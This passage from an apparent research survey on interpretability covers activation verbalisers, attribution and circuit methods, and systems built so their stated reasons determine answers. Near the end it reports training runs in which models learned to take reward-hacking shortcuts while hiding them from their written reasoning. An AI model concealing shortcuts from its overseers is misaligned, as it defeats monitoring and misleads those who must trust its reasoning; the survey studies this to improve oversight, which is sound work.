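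To test whether the descriptions reveal how a model reached its answer, Denamganaï adapted experiments in which researchers plant hints in questions. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written steps. Suppose a model answers B without a hint but switches to D when the prompt says that a Stanford professor favours D, so the hint caused the answer. In a control version, the professor favours B, and the model answers B as it would have done anyway. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the hinted letter. A reader would need to see the run without a hint to tell them apart, and no reader of the descriptions saw it.

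The activations contained information about the cause. On two sets of questions, a probe distinguished the two situations with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. Judges and other automatic readers of the descriptions gained at most 8%.

The causal hints always pointed to wrong answers, while the control hints often pointed to right ones, so a reader who knew the subject could have guessed which hints were causal without any insight into the model. To remove this shortcut, Denamganaï also computed scores using only questions where every hint was wrong. On one such set, the probe still reached 0.84 for Qwen.

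The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples of this distinction, while the verbaliser was not told what to look for. Denamganaï also read the descriptions at only one position, chosen because the probe worked best there, and the hint might have appeared in descriptions at other positions. Still, an unprompted description would be most useful when an investigator does not yet know what to look for and so cannot train a probe for it.

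### Does a description add anything to the input text?

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ask whether such descriptions contain privileged information, meaning information available only by looking inside the model. They tested two methods older than autoencoders. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of an ordinary language model, while Latent Interpretation Tuning trains a model to answer questions about activations.

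Earlier researchers had tested both methods by, for example, taking activations from a text that named a country and asking which currency the country uses. Li and colleagues added a control that received the text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the trained method averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. The control also averaged 64%, so a good score on these questions is no evidence that a method has recovered anything from the activations beyond the input text.

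They then trained a model on biographies of invented people with invented countries and favourite foods. Neither method recovered any of these facts from the model's activations, although the model had learned them. They also tried the reverse, teaching the facts to the verbaliser but not to the model it described. The trained method then gave the "right" favourite food 45% of the time, evidently by drawing on the verbaliser's own knowledge, since the activations came from a model that had never encountered these people.

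Activation oracles have done better on a test of this kind. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations, using about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about a model's hidden instructions, and others were about which words came just before or after the activation. They then applied an oracle to versions of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals.

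The secret word was not in the prompt, and the oracle had trained only on the original Gemma, which had no secret, so its correct answers came from the activations. But it was wrong about four times in five. Reading the activations was not always necessary either, because people can also extract such secrets by starting a sentence with "The secret is" and letting the model finish it. The oracles matched or beat the best methods of that sort on two of three secret-keeping tasks.

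The auditing result for natural language autoencoders is harder to interpret. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the hidden aim, so it could have learned about the invented Oxford study from its own training. This matters to someone who wants to know whether the model was relying on the study when it added chocolate to a recipe, though not to an investigator who only wants to find out what the model has learned.

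Oracles have a different weakness, because a question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes of wording shifted the scores of their own oracles by about 10%. When they asked one oracle why a model had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. An autoencoder receives no question, so if its description mentions that a user is Russian, no question suggested that.

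### Can the checkable claims vouch for the others?

A plain-language description of a model's hidden states may include claims about the conversation, which anyone can check against the text, and claims about the model, such as that it suspected a test, which nobody can look up. In a study that Denamganaï discusses, Blank and colleagues found that almost every autoencoder description they examined contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. They argue that if a method's verifiable claims are mostly false, people should put little confidence in its unverifiable ones.

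However, these descriptions get specific details wrong more often than general themes. A description that names the wrong Korean king may still have the right dynasty, and "the model suspects a test" is closer to a theme than to a name. An activation may also hold more about what the model will write next than about a name from several pages earlier, so a verbaliser could report plans well even if it recalls details poorly. Denamganaï adds that a description with some false claims can still be useful if its true claims are the ones that distinguish a right account from a wrong one.

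A good record on checkable claims would be only weak evidence that a verbaliser's other claims are true. A verbaliser that only summarised the conversation could get every checkable claim right and reveal nothing about the model's processing. Accuracy about the text is therefore likely whether or not the other claims are true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A poor record is stronger evidence against the other claims, because it shows that the verbaliser invents things even where the truth is easy to find. In either case, the most trustworthy claims are those that someone has tested independently, as the researchers did when they found the mismatched training examples behind the Russian replies.

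Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend much the same procedure, using descriptions to suggest hypotheses and slower methods to test them. Describing every position also becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, because each description takes about 500 tokens to write.

Demand for tools that translate activations into text is growing anyway, because models may be writing down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written steps. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could help within 18 months. These tools now underlie some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models, but in December 2026 the team did not yet consider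 them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

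## Can an explanation that fits a model's behaviour get its mechanism wrong?

Before researchers trained networks to describe activations in sentences, they used attribution and circuit methods to explain models. Attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. Circuit methods identify internal parts of a network and describe what they do. Either kind of explanation can fit everything researchers have seen a model do and still be wrong about how the model does it.

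### Scoring the inputs

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that imitates a model's behaviour on inputs similar to a chosen one. To explain how a program classified an email, LIME deletes random words from it, runs the program on each altered copy and records the outputs. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, with the copies closest to the original counting most. If deleting "invoice" usually lowers the program's spam score, "invoice" gets a positive weight.

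LIME can show that a model relies on bad reasons for its answers. One program classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism, and was right 94% of the time on new messages from the same collection. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the program had learned a pattern peculiar to that collection. But Ribeiro and his co-authors claimed only that an explanation would match the model near one input. They accepted that it often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model.

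Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based another method, SHAP, on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the n features of an input. If v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are known, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

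where the sum covers every set S of the other features. The score is the average change when feature i joins, over all the orders in which the features could be added.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a lender's model that adds 4 to an applicant's risk score for having both a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit, but adds nothing for either alone. A second model, invented here for comparison, adds 2 for each.

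| The applicant has | Joint model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0 | 0 |
| Only a short history | 0 | 2 |
| Only heavy credit use | 0 | 2 |
| Both problems | 4 | 4 |

If every past applicant had both problems or neither, the two models agree on all the data and get the same Shapley scores. Suppose an applicant has both problems, and a missing feature takes its value from a reference applicant who has neither. Each order of adding the two features has a weight of ½, so the Shapley score for a short history is ½(0 − 0) + ½(4 − 0) = 2 in the joint model and ½(2 − 0) + ½(4 − 2) = 2 in the additive one. Heavy credit use also gets 2 in both. But if the applicant pays off enough debt that credit use is no longer heavy, the risk score falls from 4 to 0 in the joint model and only to 2 in the additive one.

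This matters for the notices in which American lenders must state the factors they actually used. Suppose the joint model also adds 3 for late payments and 2.5 for recent credit applications. If the lender gives the two reasons with the highest Shapley scores, as researchers at Wells Fargo proposed, it will name late payments and recent applications. Correcting either would help the applicant less than correcting the figure for credit use, which would lower the model's output by 4. If that figure was a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the notice.

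Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley scores are the only additive scores of this kind that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The theorem is sometimes a reason to prefer SHAP to LIME, whose usual settings break at least one of these conditions. But it guarantees only that each model has one set of scores, and many models can share the same set. Sun reports that researchers have recently adapted both methods to language models that write long answers, where the same limit applies.

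### Scrambled networks and models built to mislead

In image recognition, attribution methods produce saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered. A map that outlines a bird looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird". In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depended on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, to destroy everything it had learned. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

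A method that explains what a network has learned should produce different maps after either change. Simple gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output, passed both tests, as did a method called GradCAM. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps hardly changed when the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector produces strikingly similar pictures without using any information from a network. With two other methods, the bird remained visible after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, although the map's underlying values had changed.

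*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) cast doubt on the verdict on Guided Backprop. It found that the outcome of the weight test depended on the images and the task. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and the network's task was to name only one. Guided Backprop highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. Even a clear pass would show only that a map depends on the network, and a wrong map can depend on it too.

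A model's owner may also want the explanation to be wrong. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used data on criminal defendants, crime rates and loan applicants to build programs that judged real cases by race or gender alone. The explanations from LIME and SHAP nevertheless pointed to features unrelated to race or gender. Both methods learn about a program from altered inputs, which often look unlike any real case, so a program can behave well on those inputs and still discriminate against real people. An auditor who could only query such a program and read its explanations might have approved it.

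Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that explaining opaque models perpetuates bad practice when decisions can seriously harm people, and that designers should instead build models people can understand. Her examples came from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. The case is strong where a short rule predicts about as well as an opaque model. For example, a bank that applies a published income threshold doesn't need LIME to explain its decisions. The argument is less useful for language models, because nobody knows how to replace them with a short rule.

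### Three measures of faithfulness, three different winners

Researchers have proposed many numerical measures of faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues show that these can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In their example, a model gives a score of 20 to an input with four features. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

Infidelity is the average squared difference between an explanation's numbers and those falls. The two other measures use only the explanation's two highest-ranked features. Sufficiency is how far the model's score falls when only those two features remain, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls when they are removed. For a faithful explanation, sufficiency should be small and comprehensiveness large.

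| Explanation | Numbers for the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one measure. Explanation A perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it does badly on the other measures because the features interact. When all but its top two features are removed, the score is only 1 out of 20.

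Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these measures is a faulty version of another. A list of important features could mean that the answer depends on them, that they are enough to support it, or that the list's numbers predict how changing each feature would affect the answer. Calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify which of these is meant, so whoever uses a measure has to justify it by what the explanation is for. An applicant deciding which debt to pay off, for instance, needs to know how changing one thing would affect the answer. Once a measure is chosen, an explanation can still be clearly right or wrong.

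All three measures compare the model's outputs on different inputs. If two models give the same output for every input, no measure of this kind can distinguish them, even if one carries and the other looks up the last digit.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Circuit methods look inside the network for a circuit, a small part that supposedly produces a particular behaviour, like the size and last-digit routes for 36 + 59. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the two usual tests. A circuit is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour without the rest of the network.

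Researchers still have to explain what the circuit computes, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes a theoretical foundation for doing so. They write down an algorithm with named intermediate values and a map from the network's activations to those values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions have matching effects on both. Changing the network and then applying the map must give the same result as applying the map first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

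Suppose a network is given four letters and should answer yes if the first pair and the second pair both match or if neither does, and no otherwise. The answer for A A B C is no, because only the first pair matches, and the answer for D E F G is yes, because neither pair does. One algorithm for this task checks the first pair, then the second, and compares the results. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, a researcher runs it on A A B C but replaces the activations that supposedly hold the first pair's result with those from a run on D E F G. Making the same swap in the algorithm changes its answer to yes, because both stored results are now "no match". If the network's answer also changes to yes, the network and the algorithm agree on this swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which they agree.

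This is a much harder test than matching outputs. A network that solved the task another way would give the right answer for both sets of letters, but we would have no particular reason to expect it to answer yes after the swap.

### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated whether such tests single out one explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. When both inputs are 1, the first check in the first method passes and the second fails, while both checks in the second method fail. The methods therefore have different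 intermediate values even though they always give the same answer.

The network was small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each could be consistently interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways on average. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each might be implemented. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for both algorithms.

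The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. Choosing the simplest interpretation did not narrow them down to one.

The totals may overstate how many of these explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations, but both could be true if the network contains spare copies of the algorithm. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. Neither point explains how two different algorithms could both pass every test.

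Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, traced part of the problem to the map between a network's activations and the algorithm used to explain it. They proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. One assumption is that each layer preserves all the information about the input. A complicated enough map can then compute the algorithm's intermediate values itself and produce activations that lead to the required output.

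The effect also appeared in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With a flexible map, they matched a sensible algorithm for this task to models with random weights and got an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, even though those models could not do the task. With linear maps, the accuracy came close to perfect only in a fully trained model.

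The earlier worked example gave an intervention a likelihood ratio of 9, assuming that a model which had not used the stated route would pass only 10% of the time. A flexible map can raise that rate until right and wrong algorithms pass equally often, which lowers the ratio to 1. Researchers can avoid this by allowing only simple maps, but this assumes that networks store information simply, and there is good evidence that they store some of it in more complicated ways. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs, so it is still worth testing a map on unfamiliar inputs.

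### What twelve neurons can and cannot show

Most intervention tests on language models are simpler than this. For example, when Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had no such effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines what such a result leaves open. It uses smaller models and groups of only 12 neurons, so that all 4,096 subsets of a group could be tested.

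Yavuz's first group of 12 neurons passed the usual checks but didn't appear to hold anything specific to the question. The model had to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting the 12 neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero made almost no difference. The effect carried over to reworded and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, almost nothing changed, because the values were nearly the same every time. The neurons seem to have supplied a steady signal that the model needed regardless of the country.

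The second experiment used questions with an intermediate step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a question whose answer was Simba into the longer question. Across three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate name in 28 of 32 cases, while copying random neurons never did. The 12 neurons were evidently involved in the answer, which comparing ordinary outputs could not have established. The 40 in Carmen's problem, by contrast, might have been a copy that had no effect on the answer.

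The group was still a poor candidate for *the* mechanism. In the *Lion King* case, four of the 12 neurons were enough to change one model's preference, and seven and eight were enough in the others. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference alone. Copying in values from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect came from disruption rather than anything about Simba. Separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

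Intervening on a group of neurons can therefore show that their values affect the answer. Researchers would also need to compare those values with values from other questions to learn what the neurons represent, and look for other parts of the model that could replace them before concluding that they are necessary.

### Different circuits, same mechanism?

Circuits found by automated methods also vary from one search to the next. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that they can change substantially when researchers swap in equivalent examples or paraphrase the prompts, and proposes searches that are guaranteed to be stable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several circuits that overlap little but are all faithful to the model's behaviour. A large network has so many combinations of connections that some very different ones will produce nearly identical outputs.

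These differences may be superficial. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task, in which a model sees A B C D and later A B C, and must continue with D. They varied how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and looked specialised, but connections found only in the circuits for one group of tokens also helped with the other groups. A core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

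A null result like this could mean that the tests were too weak. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to use two different rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pair, and their methods did detect the difference. They conclude that different wiring is not enough evidence of different mechanisms. In their copying task, each search seems to have produced one of many partial descriptions of the same mechanism.

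That conclusion doesn't hold everywhere. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also found that circuits changed with defensible choices of method, but its circuits could not replace one another. The circuits found also depend on how finely researchers divide the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that circuits made of large components recur across examples of a task but overlap heavily with the circuits for other tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example. Someone who finds two different circuits has to swap them and compare the results before deciding whether they are competing explanations.

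### When an imperfect explanation is good enough

The philosopher Will Fleisher has defended simplified explanations of AI models by comparing them to idealisations in science. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, but it still helps people understand why a sealed container may burst when heated. An explanation that distorts a model's workings could likewise help people understand the patterns that matter for some purpose.

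Méloux and colleagues consider a similar reply to their own results, that if an explanation lets people predict and control a model, it may not matter that other explanations would do so equally well. They cite a dispute over interventions that may work by activating a pathway the model does not normally use. Defenders of the method answered, in part, that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model.

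This defence is fair as long as the purpose is stated and somebody knows where the idealisation fails. Physicists, for example, know that the gas law fails at high pressure. The additive account of the lender's joint model is good enough for scoring applicants like the past ones, but it can mislead someone with only one of the two problems. LIME users can measure how well the simple model fits the altered inputs, but Slack and colleagues' programs show that a good fit there may reveal little about real cases.

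A different reply is that several explanations can be true at once because they describe the model at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that a circuit can have a different interpretation at each level, but argues that researchers must choose one level before comparing two models. Otherwise, any two models with the same outputs would count as having the same mechanism.

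This reply does not reconcile the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted, because those were at the same level. It does help with 36 + 59, where "the model adds the two numbers" and "the model combines an estimate with a last-digit lookup" are both true and the second is more detailed. "The model carries the 1" is a rival to the lookup explanation because it is equally detailed, and Ameisen and colleagues' interventions on the last digit are evidence against carrying.

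## Can a system be built so that its stated reasons do the work?

Researchers use circuit and attribution methods to try to establish how an existing model reached its answer. A designer can instead build a system whose answer has to come from its stated reasons. The most direct way is to have a model write its reasons as a computer program and run the program to get the answer.

### Running the reasons as a program

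*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) divides the work between a language model and a solver. The model translates a question into a program with comments in plain English. The solver, ordinary software such as a Python interpreter, runs the program. For example, if a car park has 3 cars in it and 2 more arrive, the model writes code to add 3 and 2, and the interpreter calculates 5.

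The answer depends only on the program. If the model had written 3 × 2, the answer would have been 6. The program is therefore a faithful account of how the solver got the answer, even if the program is bad.

Lyu and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary chain of thought, using Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI withdrew in March 2023. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of their ten question sets.

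| Questions | Ordinary chain of thought | Executed program |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| Working out dates | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Family relationships | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | 72.5 | 63.0 |

Requiring faithfulness did not reduce accuracy on the first three sets, but it lowered accuracy by almost ten percentage points on StrategyQA, which asks questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. These questions are often hard because they require recalling facts, which a solver cannot help with. Codex also made many syntax errors in Datalog, the logic language it had to use.

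Correct answers to the arithmetic problems often depended on running the programs. Accuracy fell by 50.8 points when Codex wrote a program and then predicted the result itself. When it answered without any steps, it got 19.6% right, so it evidently didn't know most of the answers when it wrote the programs.

The solver's guarantee does not cover how the model chose what to write. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, the model supplies densities for the pear and the water, and the solver compares them. The model might have recalled the pear's density, or it might have picked a figure that makes the pear float, as Claude 3.5 Haiku picked 0.8 as the value of a cosine to reach the user's answer. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage is still opaque.

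The English comments have no guarantee either, because the solver ignores them. Removing them from the examples in the prompt made little difference to accuracy on three of the four question sets tested. Someone who can't read code and relies on the comments is reading an ordinary rationale, which may not match the program.

A program can also be faithful and invalid. Codex correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but one of its steps stated that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. When people reviewed the rationales behind correct answers, they judged more than 90% of those for arithmetic completely correct, but only 67% of those for StrategyQA. (Some of the reviewers' objections were themselves mistaken.)

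A similar system, *Logic-LM* (2023), has a model translate logic problems into symbols for a solver, and promises faithful reasoning as long as the translation is correct. In this report's terms, that condition concerns validity, because the solver's answer comes from the translation whether or not the translation is correct. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) traces essentially all the wrong solutions in its baseline tests to the model's encoding of the problem, because the solvers are sound. For example, if a meeting must end before 3 o'clock and the model writes "by 3 o'clock", a perfect solver may schedule it to end at 3.

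### Programs that repeat an answer the model already had

Codex needed its programs, but newer models can often solve the problem before they write one. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models at scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block-stacking tasks. The prompt told the models to let the program find the solution. In 85% of the attempts, the models still tried out or ruled out possible solutions in their written reasoning, and in 77% that part of the reasoning contained a complete answer.

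Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in chairs 1 to 3. Ann must be to the left of Bob, and Cy can't be in chair 1. In its reasoning, a model chooses to put Ann in chair 1, Bob in 2 and Cy in 3, and then it writes a program. The table shows four things the program might do with that seating, and how many of the 1,791 programs that ran did each.

| Use of the earlier answer | In the seating problem | Programs |
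|---|---|---|
| Prints it | Outputs the seating without searching | 47 |
| Fixes part of it | Puts Ann in chair 1 and searches for the rest | 88 |
| Steers the search towards it | Tries Cy in chair 3 first | 28 |
| Ignores it | Tests seatings against both rules | 1,628 |

Even a program that only prints the seating is faithful in the narrow sense, because running it produced the output. But it contains no reasons, and the solver adds nothing to what the model already decided. When the earlier answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently.

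Checking a program's output reveals little about whether it searched. When the earlier answer was right, all 26 printing programs passed, as did at least 93% of every other kind, so a pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Independent programs also shared some errors with the reasoning. Of those 84 programs, 37 gave the same wrong answer, perhaps because the model had misread the problem before producing either.

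Warning the models not to solve the problem themselves reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues reduced it by 97%, without lowering accuracy, by replacing the values in the problem with placeholders and giving the real values to the program only when it ran. A model that doesn't have people's schedules, for example, can't work out the meeting time in advance.

Hiding the values from the model makes it much harder to write a program to fit a particular answer, but it doesn't reveal why the model chose that program. Suppose Ana and Ben's bank has a language model turn its lending policy into code. If the model sees Ben's application first, it could write a rule to exclude him. If it sees only the field names, it can't single out Ben, but it could still choose a rule because of its effect on people in his postcode. Running the code would show exactly how the bank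 applied the rule, but not that the model chose it for that reason.

### Limiting what the answer can read

A concept bottleneck is a two-stage network for tasks that are hard to write as a program, such as recognising a bird. The first stage scores features that people have named, such as a red crown or a hooked beak, and the second predicts the species from those scores alone. A user who thinks the beak is straight can change the hooked-beak score and see whether the predicted species changes.

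Decimal scores can still carry information beyond the features they are named for. A reader would take 0.91 and 0.93 both to mean "red crown", but the second stage could learn to treat them as signs of different species. Rounding every score to yes or no removes most of this hidden information, but the network can then no longer distinguish two species that share all the named features.

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) describes a similar restriction for language models. A model normally calculates each new activation from those at earlier positions in the text. The paper uses an attention mask to block some of these connections, so that the explanation can draw on the question, but the claim that follows can draw only on the explanation.

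This does not guarantee that the claim depends on the explanation. Each position in the explanation holds an activation as well as a word, and that activation contains information about the question. The claim can use this information even if the words are irrelevant.

Their experiments with computer code are consistent with this weakness. A small model received a short program, wrote an explanation of it and then stated facts such as its running time. With the mask in place, a classifier could recover the facts perfectly from the explanation's activations, but none of the 20 explanations the researchers reviewed was correct. The model stated the facts correctly 80% of the time with the mask and 100% without it. The classifier's accuracy fell to 70% when it could see only the model's probabilities for the next word, not the activations. The review of the explanations is weak evidence because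 these runs used a faulty method of converting tokens to text, and the training data contained mismatched explanations.

A stricter design would pass only the words of the explanation to a second model, much as a Python interpreter receives only the code. The second model could not draw on the first model's activations, but it could lose accuracy if the explanation left out something it needed. If the two models were trained together, they might learn to use words in unusual ways, like the imagined autoencoder that swaps "reward" and "penalty". This would be less likely if the second model had never trained with the first.

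### Training the rationale against a checker

Ananthula and Kumarappan mainly studied a third approach, which leaves the model free to read everything but trains its rationale to contain what a checker would conclude. Each training example has a problem, a rationale and a claim. An outside program, such as a proof checker or a game engine, supplies the correct claim. A simple classifier then tries to predict that claim from the average of the model's activations over the rationale. Training minimises

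L = L(text) + a × L(claim) + b × L(check)

where the terms measure errors in predicting the text, in stating the claim and in the classifier's prediction, and a and b set how much the last two count. The last term pushes the model to store the checker's conclusion in the rationale's activations. The researchers call the classifier's success "coupling".

The clearest causal result came from a network with only two layers, trained on an artificial task with eight possible hidden states, each with its own rationales and claim. Without the extra training, the network learned to make the right claim every time, but in one version of the task the classifier could recover the claim from the rationale in fewer than 5% of cases. The network had apparently learned to bypass the rationale.

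The researchers used activation patching to test whether the rationale affected the claim. In 64 pairs of examples with different hidden states, they copied the rationale's activations after the first layer from one example into the other. In networks with the extra training, the claim changed to match the patched activations in 73% to 89% of cases, depending on which part of the text the classifier had read during training, compared with 31% in networks without the extra training. Patching after the second layer had no effect on any network, because no later layer could carry the change to the claim.

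These figures show that training can make a rationale's activations contribute more to the answer, at least in a tiny network with an artificial task. The other experiments used somewhat larger models and more realistic material, but mostly measured what a classifier could recover. The table compares the results with and without the extra training.

| Material | Information from the checker | Recovered with training | Recovered without |
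|---|---|---|---|
| Short proofs in Lean | Whether Lean accepts the proof | 100% | 51% |
| Positions in the game of Go | Chance of winning, in ten bands | 81% | 25% |
| Short computer programs | Twelve facts, such as running time | 98.6% | 28.6% |

In the Lean experiment, the researchers paired 1,000 proofs, some deliberately broken, with short prewritten rationales, then swapped the rationales. One correct proof that p and q are both true was now paired with the objection that proving p alone does not establish both. The classifier predicted that Lean would reject the proof, although Lean accepts it. Across 200 swapped examples, the classifier's prediction matched the rationale every time and the proof's actual status 1% of the time.

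This establishes which text the classifier was reading, but it does not make the rationale a good guide to the proof. When training applied the classifier only to the rationale, the model's own verdict was right just 64% of the time, although the classifier was always right. Applying the classifier to the whole text raised the model's accuracy to 99%, but then the information no longer had to be in the rationale.

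The Go result is less impressive than it sounds. KataGo, a strong Go program, estimated the chance of winning in 3,748 positions, and a four-layer network learned to encode that estimate in the commentary. But the researchers generated the commentary from templates that already used KataGo's estimate. When they swapped commentaries between positions, the classifier's prediction matched the new commentary only 52% to 55% of the time.

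The contrast between answers and explanations is starkest in the code experiment. A model received a program for selection sort, which orders a list by repeatedly moving the smallest remaining item into place. It correctly answered that the running time grows with the square of the list's length, but explained that the program "computes the sum of a list with a single pass", a different and much faster algorithm. The explanations gave the right running time in about 18% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

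Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the model on explanations that did not match the code, so its irrelevant prose is not surprising. But the experiment does show that an explanation can be useless even with 98.6% coupling. Increasing the weight of the checking term from 1 to 10,000 did not improve the prose, because the classifier soon became so accurate that the term was almost zero. A 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 did no better when it had already learned English than when it started from scratch. Neither model is large enough to show what current models would do.

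The researchers suggest rewarding the explanation itself when a checker confirms it. This would probably produce more accurate explanations, but a checker would give full marks to Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying the 1, which is a valid way to add but not the way the model did it. To reward faithfulness, training would also have to test whether the answer changes when the explanation does.

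### When training changes only the words

Training can also have the opposite effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without properly doing the task. The model came to mention shortcuts less, but it did not stop taking them.

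The figures come from the company's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

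If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions track the actual number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start, and the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model's references to shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to leave more shortcuts unmentioned. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

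A penalty can have this effect without targeting talk of shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with openly available models that were penalized for drifting too far from the original model. The models learned to take shortcuts but wrote reasoning about actually solving the problem. This may be because the original model would have written that kind of reasoning, so keeping it avoided the penalty.

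In either case, a reader who saw only the reasoning would have thought the models were behaving better than they were. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward removes one incentive to make it misleading, but does not make it faithful.

### Judges who write before they decide

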